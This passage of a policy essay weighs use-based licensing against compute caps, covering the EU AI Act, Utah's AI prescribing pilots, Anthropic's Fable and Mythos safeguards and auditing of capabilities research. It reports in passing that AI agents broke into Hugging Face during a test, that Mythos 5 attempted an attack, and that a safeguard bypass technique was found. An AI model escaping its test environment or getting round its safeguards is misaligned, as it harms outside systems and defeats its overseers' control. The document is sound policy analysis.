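The rules on face recognition come closest to licensing a use. Police may use live face recognition in public places only when they strictly need it for certain aims, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses they must stop and delete the results. Whether the same cameras and software are legal therefore depends on the purpose and approval of each use.

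A system counts as high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to assess that product. A system also counts as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit and policing. The tumour-marking program would probably qualify as a medical device, which is a regulated product. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks, use suitable data and test the system against measures chosen in advance.

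A use on the list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because the AI performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that files job applications by language might qualify, but never if it builds a profile of each applicant. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, but it has to document its reasoning and register the system.

The provider also has a lot of influence over how a system is classified, because the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company could describe a hiring tool as a general writing assistant and leave customers to discover that it can be used for hiring. The Act partly guards against this. A customer who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, and providers of high-risk systems must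 plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

Much of this is not yet in force. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for regulated products. European Parliament Research gives the current timetable:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
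| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Two added prohibitions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

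Some of this is ordinary bureaucratic delay, but sorting systems by use also takes more work than setting a single compute limit. Someone has to decide what adequate safety means in hiring, in policing and in lifts, and each decision needs different experts.

### Models without a particular use

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI by risk alone. The Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, because the developer of a large language model cannot say in advance what it will be used for. One customer may use it to write bedtime stories and another to screen tenants.

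The definition they adopted is based on what the model can do. A general-purpose model shows significant generality and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the developer sells it. The strictest duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it is above a compute threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. So the best-known law based on use relies on capability and compute for the models most relevant to a cap.

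The two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 try to combine the approaches. They forbid AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. A provider breaks the rule if that is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule if both of these are true:

- The system's design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
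- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably.

Under this test, a company cannot defend an image generator by calling it an art tool if any user can get forbidden pictures from it with a simple request. Customers break the rule only if they use the system to get such pictures.

Legislators could write a similar rule for general models that help people make biological weapons. It would allow a capable model only if it had good safeguards. The phrase "significant technical modification" would be hard to interpret. If someone can remove a model's refusals with an afternoon of fine-tuning, a court would have to decide whether that counts as significant. If it does not, the rule would forbid publishing the weights of any model with the dangerous ability.

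### The rule for toxic chemicals

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same kind of problem. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A list of forbidden substances would have either shut down much of the chemical industry or left out many possible weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, draws the line by purpose, using a rule called the general-purpose criterion. (The name has nothing to do with general-purpose AI.) The rule treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

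The second half of the rule makes the first half enforceable, because inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a laboratory holds but can't see what it intends to do with it. A laboratory that says it is testing antidotes could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, the treaty also limits each state to one tonne in total.

The criterion also covers weapons that nobody has listed. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any of the treaty's lists. The treaty forbade it anyway, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Member states added Novichoks to the lists the following year. The EU's prohibitions, by contrast, allow any use that legislators have not forbidden. Apps that made fake nude pictures of real people were already in circulation when the Act passed in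 2024, but the Act did not specifically prohibit them until 2026.

An AI version of the criterion would forbid powerful systems unless they were for permitted purposes and their abilities and scale matched those purposes. Some parts of this rule would work better than others.

*Type* carries over fairly well, at least for specialised products. A customer-service program does not need to write software that breaks into computers, so a regulator could ask why it has that ability and require the developer to remove it. For a general assistant the question has no clear answer, because almost any ability fits its purpose of helping people with whatever they ask.

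*Quantity* does not transfer well as a test from chemicals to AI. Someone who steals one copy of a model can make a thousand more, which a thief cannot do with a tonne of nerve agent. The amount of output is also a poor guide, because an ordinary search for medicines might propose as many molecules as a search for poisons. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least count requests and notice when a supposed vaccine laboratory asks for something odd, but nobody can do this once the weights are public.

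A test based on purpose can miss harm from AI even when everyone involved has a permitted purpose, because an AI agent can do things that neither its developer nor its user intended, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. This gap does not exist for chemicals, which have no goals, so asking what the owner intends is enough.

The treaty applies to armies, which gives it one clear advantage over the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An international regime with that exemption would leave out some of the systems that rival states fear most.

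### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Use licensing looks much better when the use is small and well understood. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

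1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is between that office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and the company. It lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. It also may not imply that Utah endorses the product. These terms would suit either a narrow program or a general model instructed to prescribe acne cream, because the state permits the service rather than the system.

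The staged review catches common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 20, the chance that the first 100 patients would include no such case is about 0.6%. If it did so with one patient in 1,000, that chance would be 90%, and still 61% for the first 500 patients. Utah can accept this because a wrong acne cream usually causes a rash, which the patient notices and a doctor can treat. For a system whose rare error might be a catastrophe, 500 good results would be very little evidence that it is safe.

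Utah sets numerical conditions in a separate pilot that responds to a shortage of mental health providers. Doctors review the first 250 cases in advance, and the AI advances to the next stage only if they agree with it more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 cases require more than 99% agreement, and monthly samples follow, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

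Even this kind of licence is controversial. Utah had earlier allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by AI. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement and that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that physicians approve every renewal during the first phase. Over the first five months the AI generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent review.

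These pilots have the advantage of an existing prohibition, which most uses of AI lack. Only licensed professionals may prescribe medicine in Utah, so an AI that prescribes is illegal until the state makes an exception. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot make that exception alone, because the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. Medicine, aviation and banking already have such agencies. Nobody needs a licence to write software or do AI research, so legislators would first have to create a general prohibition on those uses.

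### Fable and Mythos

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organisations that defend computer systems or do biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which lets them do work that Fable blocks.

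Regulating this model by its weights would take a very useful product away from the public, while regulating it by Fable's safeguards would ignore what the weights can do. A regulator that licensed uses instead could give Fable a general licence and Mythos a restricted one. Anthropic currently decides for itself who is trustworthy enough to use Mythos, but under a licensing regime the state would set or approve the criteria.

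The safeguards seem to make little difference to ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, with the gap due to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But getting the safeguards right took some time. When Anthropic introduced the first such pair in June, it sent requests on risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this would affect under 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company removed about 85% of the biology blocks, which suggests it had come to see most of them as unnecessary. It still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

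Someone also found a technique to get around the safeguards. The United States responded with export controls, and both products became unavailable for a time. They returned at the start of July with a new filter that stops this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If 1% of attempts still succeeded, and each was independent, an attacker would need about 70 attempts for an even chance of success. The figure is better than it may sound, because Anthropic has an opportunity to notice 70 suspicious requests and close the account.

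All of this depends on Anthropic keeping the weights secure, since a thief who copied them would escape its filters and have something much closer to Mythos than to Fable. A licence for Fable would therefore need a security condition, which has nothing to do with how customers use Fable.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on filters of this kind because it intended to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Instead, it tried to weaken the dangerous ability itself by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks before the release, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

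On Moonshot's own hacking test, a version without these measures scored 90.5% and the filtered version scored 81%. The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 points out of 57.5). The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one but was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

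The effect may have been modest for two reasons. First, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming. Second, filtering the later stages of training would not remove what the base had already learned, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training.

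Compared with Anthropic's approach, filtering has the advantage of surviving theft and publication, since the thief gets the weakened model. It has three costs:

- It affects defenders as much as attackers, because the weights are the same for everyone.
- The company cannot correct it after release, whereas Anthropic changed its filters in July and again in August.
- Someone with the weights may be able to restore the ability by fine-tuning, as Black and colleagues partly did with Evo 2.

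Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend hacking ability beyond what existing models can do. This promise is weaker than it seems because it permits any skill that another model already has, even if that model is available only to vetted organisations. A public model that scores 81% might be more dangerous than a restricted one that scores 90%. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, and it may be right. A regulator who licensed uses would have little influence over whether people used a published model for attack or defence, because its users are unknown and no company controls their access to it.

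### Harm before anyone uses the system

The main objection to a line based on use is that the worst harms might happen before any customer is involved, through an accident in training or testing, internal use, or theft. A system might also act against the wishes of the people using it, even if their purpose was legal.

The AI Act supports much of this. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. In Europe, a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been outside the Act until the agents got out. The Act also excludes systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which might exempt Evo 2 and perhaps an unreleased model that only does AI research. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse covers human behaviour and interaction with other systems,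 but not a system that pursues an aim of its own. Protection against theft appears only in the chapter on general-purpose models, which relies on capability rather than use.

Defenders of use rules reply that most of AI's benefits and harms depend on deployment. A prescribing system helps nobody until patients can use it. Biased hiring, fraud, bad medical advice and intrusive surveillance all require someone to put a system to use. If regulators focused on training, they might forbid a lot of harmless research and still miss a dishonest landlord's use of a weak model.

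Drawing the line by use is mostly right for the harms people have suffered so far, but much less convincing for loss of control, which is the usual reason for wanting a cap. The Hugging Face attack and Mythos 5's attempted attack both happened in tests, and a more capable system might do more damage during testing. Use rules therefore work well for setting the conditions of a licence, such as which drugs an AI may prescribe or who may have Mythos, but poorly for deciding what nobody may build.

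Internal use is the only part of the objection that better drafting could largely answer. The AI Act already counts a company's "own use" of a system as putting it into service, but the exemptions for research then free the company from the Act's rules. Legislators could remove those exemptions for the most capable models and list "designing a more capable AI system" as a prohibited or licensed use. Inspectors would then have to monitor work inside the laboratory, and the law would have to distinguish designing a more capable system from the ordinary programming that the same models do.

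## Which research and development would the cap cover?

A compute cap becomes less restrictive as research makes training more efficient, so some proposals would also limit work that makes AI more capable, regardless of which model uses it. Such a limit could apply to unreleased models that do AI research inside the companies that developed them, which rules on use mostly don't cover. But companies and inspectors would need a definition of AI research that they can use across thousands of projects, many with more than one purpose.

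Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in progress as well as the steady yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. After another discovery of that size, a model that used to take 7 × 10^24 FLOP would fit under their prohibited level of 10^24, perhaps with little warning. Someone might also find a way to build AI without deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that today's leading models depend on. The new method might use so little compute that no FLOP limit would affect it.

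### What counts as a capabilities activity

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want AI companies to spend less of their compute on making AI more capable, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. This is a form of pacing, but a treaty could use the same definition for a cap. They think a good definition has three properties:

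- Cutting back the listed activities would slow AI progress substantially.
- This would stay true even if companies changed or renamed their work to escape the definition.
- Reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagreed about how useful it was.

A cap on everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one. They want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to make AI safer and to keep giving outsiders access to their models. That access spreads power and lets the public see what the models can do. If serving customers counted towards the cap, a company might keep its best models for itself.

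The proposal would also exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the cap, but both exemptions are optional. If officials found it too hard to decide which projects qualify, they could count all such work as capabilities activities.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) shows how a company could apply a definition like this to its records. The company would log and classify every job that runs on its chips. A job's compute counts towards capabilities if the job improves them at all, even if it also improves safety.

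| Use of compute | Counts towards capabilities? |
|---|---|
| Experiments to improve algorithms or data | Yes |
| Producing or filtering training data | Yes |
| Training more capable models | Yes |
| Running AI agents inside the company to help with any of these | Yes |
| Serving customers | No, but the company reports separately any use that feeds back into training |
| Checking for misuse | No |
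| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | No |
| Chips standing idle | No |

In one illustration, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers.

Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work toward the cap by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Suppose a company may use 20% of its compute on capabilities. If a regulator wrongly counts a harmless project that uses 2%, the company has 18% left for capabilities work. If the company passes off capabilities experiments that use 10% as safety research, it can use 30% on capabilities, one and a half times the limit. The preference is sensible, but safety projects with useful side effects would have to compete with capabilities projects for the same 20%, and a company under commercial pressure might well cut the safety projects first.

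They also think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. A hundred projects that each take 0.001% of a company's compute add up to only 0.1%, so misclassifying them all would barely change the total. Not having to classify them precisely would avoid many arguments, but this approach works less well for a cap meant to last for decades, because a small experiment can produce an important idea. During a slowdown of a few months, the company would still need large experiments to develop that idea, and those would count toward the cap, but over decades other people could develop it.

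A limit on the share of compute also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute triples in a year, 20% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, which is close to the 66% in Dean and Larsen's illustration. A lasting cap would need to set a fixed amount of compute or a percentage that falls over time.

### Checking the classification

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures about every two weeks and that an outside auditor check them. Each report would describe about 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random but weighted by compute so that larger projects were more likely to appear. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in this category, the chance that all 30 projects were genuine would be about 4%. If it had mislabelled 1%, the chance would be 74%. If a company cheated on a large scale, the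 sample would therefore probably include a mislabelled project, but a reader would still have to recognise it from the description.

Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that companies will cheat by using computing power left out of their records or by misclassifying capabilities work. Either could happen without anyone deliberately lying, as employees learn which descriptions get a project approved. With stronger auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay at around 6% even if companies had strong incentives to cheat.

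### Three projects that are hard to classify

**Reinforcement learning for a medical product.** A company trains a general model to make better diagnoses, for a service it will sell to hospitals. The training might also teach the model to weigh conflicting evidence and check its own conclusions, which would help it do AI research, even though the project looks like narrow product development. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, any such gain makes the compute count toward the cap. A regulator could test the model on programming and mathematics before and after the training, but the company would already have used the compute, and a small gain would be hard to tell from chance. The decision is much easier if the company trains a separate model that only reads scans.

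**Interpretability work that improves training.** Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to find out whether it is deceiving people. If a team discovers that part of the network does nothing useful, and engineers use the finding to train the next model more cheaply, the project would fall under the cap, although nobody could have known that when it began. In an earlier case, researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and the method became central to making chatbots that people would pay for. A regulator would have to guess a project's results in advance or reclassify it afterwards.

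**Cheaper answers for customers.** An engineer finds a way to run a model with half the compute. Customers benefit, but so does training, because reinforcement learning involves running the model many times to produce attempts for the training program to grade. If running the model takes up 60% of a company's capabilities compute, halving that cost lets the company do about 43% more with the same budget:

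1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.43

The work may take so little compute that a limit on capabilities compute would do little to stop it, even if everyone agreed that the work counted toward the limit. This is a more serious problem for the definition than the medical product is, because a regulator can infer almost nothing about a project's effect from how much compute it uses.

A company that pauses on its own can avoid some of these disputes. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that it could define the pause by its own teams and projects. It could stop only its frontier training runs, or stop small-scale capabilities research as well, and move the staff to safety and product work. A treaty could not easily do this because companies divide their work differently.

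### Research limits in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go further than a compute budget by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Research on better ways to train a model across scattered small clusters would plausibly fall into the second group. The restrictions would start with certain kinds of machine learning research and could later extend to other approaches to AI. States would again make exceptions for safe, specialised uses.

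The drafters largely agree that governments should not tell scientists what they may study, and call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend restricting some AI research on the grounds that a compute limit alone would not hold, and point out that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Machine learning is also much harder to separate from ordinary science than nuclear weapons research is, because biologists, astronomers and engineers all use it. The drafters hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that these may have to be fairly broad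 within it.

Detection is the other main difficulty, because an idea leaves no trace that a satellite could photograph. The drafters offer a partial solution. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so states could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that every permitted training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research. This check is clever because it also makes a secret discovery worth much less to a company, which could not use it in a large run.

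The cap would not stop people from testing new algorithms in runs too small to need approval. The estimate of the number of researchers also counts only people, although AI agents now do some of the work. An inspector could interview every expert in a country and still miss a project that one of them had given to a thousand agents.

Some critics fear that governments would misuse the power to track researchers. The drafters reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be far worse, and suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison supports tracking researchers only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without an agreement.

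### Where self-improvement begins

A narrower cap would forbid only recursive self-improvement and would not restrict human researchers. In September 2026, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, called for something close to this in *We must pressure AI companies*. The paper supported the UN human rights chief's request that countries press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid self-improvement "without human oversight".

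Brakel and Anthropic may not mean the same thing by "recursive self-improvement". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet. Under that definition, companies had nothing to limit immediately. Brakel's request makes more sense if the term includes AI systems that do much of the research while people direct them.

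A ban on full autonomy would be easy to evade, since a company could keep one person to approve each step. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. If engineers spent as much time reading code as before, they would spend an eighth as long on each line. Anthropic has found that human review is a bottleneck, and it uses another copy of Claude to look for mistakes. A rule requiring human oversight would therefore have to specify how much time, understanding and authority the overseer needs.

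A ban on any AI help with AI research would be too broad. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, so the company would have to change nearly everything it does. The ban would also stop some safety research. In one experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to find a way for a weak model to reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still, supporters of a cap want more research of this kind.

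Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI would fall between these two bans. To enforce it, inspectors would need to measure how much of the research AI is doing and how much that speeds up the research.

### Measuring the automation of research

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest number to collect, but it is a poor measure of who is in charge. An engineer can decide what a change should do, reject two attempts and accept a third without typing a line. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. The 88% figure is more useful for a cap because it measures how independently the AI works, though a company could keep it high by asking people to make trivial contributions.

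Google DeepMind also said that its progress had not sped up significantly. It attributed one new model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, *The News International* reported. The situation may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "self-improvement" to mean any AI help in building the next model. A regulator could not enforce a limit on self-improvement when a single company describes it in such different ways.

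Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Under a cap, employees would have a reason to underestimate it.

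Standard tests are harder to bias. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the test does not measure how much faster real training has become. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, misread the result to mean that Claude's own code ran 52 times faster.

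Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why research as a whole speeds up much less than this. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the overall speedup is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI works 50 times faster than people, research and development as a whole goes about twice as fast when AI does half the work, 8 times as fast when it does 90%, and 34 times as fast when it does 99%. The overall speed depends mostly on the share of work that people still do, so an inspector should pay particular attention to the tasks that AI cannot yet take over, such as choosing which experiments to run.

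Anthropic has tried to measure this too. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, asked Claude what to do next, and had another copy of Claude judge the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Epoch AI has built a separate test called InnovationEval, and Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that early results suggest AI cannot yet do so.

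None of these measures would work alone as a legal limit, but together they suggest that in 2026 AI was doing most of the routine work while people were still making most of the important choices.

### Requiring older models for AI research

A regulator could avoid measuring automation by restricting which models companies may use for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) describes two versions. Under a lag, a company may use only models that have reached a certain age, or newer ones that are no more capable. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of capability.

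With an eleven-month lag, Anthropic's researchers would have had to work in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4, which sped up the test code by a factor of 3, instead of Mythos Preview, which sped it up by a factor of 52. The company could still have trained Mythos Preview and sold it to customers, unless the rule also covered use outside the company.

The two authors think a limit on capabilities compute is as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The compute limit slows progress immediately, while the lag or freeze has more effect over the long term. A lag also looks easier to check than a definition of research, because Dean and Larsen's records would show which model did each internal job and whether it started any AI research. A freeze would be harder because someone would have to measure capability and choose the level.

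### The California lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

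Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies they are suing are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They also say they have had to divert money from other work to deal with the danger. They use the companies' own warnings as evidence, including one that AI may soon begin to improve itself without human intervention.

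A judge who wanted to grant the request would have to define the same terms as a treaty negotiator, with less technical help. The order would have to specify which models count as more capable and how much human direction makes research lawful. It would also bind only the companies in the case, so developers in China and elsewhere could continue.

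## What would an applicant have to prove to get a licence?

Wherever states draw the line, a regulator still has to decide whether to license each system on the permitted side, usually with incomplete evidence. The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the 1938 American drug law, a company could normally sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, even if the agency had been too busy to act. Since 1962, the company has had to show that a new medicine is effective as well as safe, and it cannot sell the medicine until the FDA approves it, however long that takes.

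### Four proposals

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited, puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Under its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, nobody could develop or deploy a system without a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. If a developer broke this rule, the regulator could revoke its licence, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

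The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reach a similar position in two steps. Stan reports that it would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from the department. Developers could not get approval during the pause, however strong their evidence, because nobody would be there to review it. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that liked AI could rush out weak rules. In September Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

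*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Amodei in June 2026, proposed a milder system. A third party would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found, in light of the tests, that the risk was unacceptable. In legal terms, the developer would bear the burden of producing evidence, and the government would bear the burden of persuasion.

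One of several options in the framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, and it might have to sue. If a competent evaluator with enough time and access still could not tell whether a model was dangerous, the agency could not stop it.

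Amodei compares this to aviation, but aviation is stricter. A manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft design meets the standards before airlines may carry passengers in it. The regulator can withhold approval without showing that the design is dangerous.

The newest of the four is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed federal law published on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to an unreleased model that does AI research inside its own company. The developer would clearly have to produce evidence, but whether it would also have to persuade testers that the system is safe depends on what counts as passing. Doubt would count against the developer if testers had to certify that the system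 is safe, but might not if they only had to report their findings.

| Proposal | What must happen before release | If nobody can tell whether the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A safety case, needed for development too | No licence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A plan before development, then federal approval | No approval |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testing before use or deployment | Depends on the pass mark |
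| Amodei and Anthropic | Third-party testing and published results | The developer may release it |

American courts might not accept the stricter versions. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting the release of open models, or online access to models, would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a quick court decision. If judges applied that reasoning to AI models, a rule that made the agency sue would be much easier to defend than ControlAI's. However, Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects the weights themselves, which would give the government some grounds to defend a stricter rule.

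### Before and during training

ControlAI would require a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant would submit a plan for reducing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Roll Call describes it, would also require developers to file plans before development.

ControlAI's plan would require a separate compute licence for data centres faster than 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100 chips. Their owners would have to track the hardware and check who their customers were. A data centre at that threshold would need more than three years at full rated speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the compute licence would cover many operators who could not realistically carry out a licensable training run alone but might contribute to one.

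Nobody can observe a model's abilities before it is trained, so a regulator reviewing a plan before training can judge only the developer's preparations. It can ask how the developer protects the weights, who has the authority to stop the run, and which results would make them stop it. It could also set points during training when the developer must test saved copies of the model. If tests were required at 10^25 FLOP and each time the total compute doubled, a run of 10^26 FLOP would include four tests before the final one.

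Read strictly, ControlAI's demand for a safety case before development would require a developer to prove that a system is safe before it exists. A more workable version would require one safety case for the training run and another for the finished model.

Sanders and Casar would have their department monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Anthropic's framework would not require developers to get approval for training. A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It could therefore use an unreleased successor for AI research for months before anyone outside the company read about it. Amodei later proposed putting evaluators inside each company, which would shorten that delay.

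### The safety case

British regulators made safety cases standard in the offshore oil industry after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before then, operators had mostly followed prescribed rules. Now each operator must work out what could go wrong on its own platform and explain why its precautions are enough. The method suits a technology that changes quickly, because the regulator does not have to write a rule for every design.

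For a general model sold with safeguards, the part of the case about biological weapons might make these claims:

- Filters block nearly all requests for help with a weapon.
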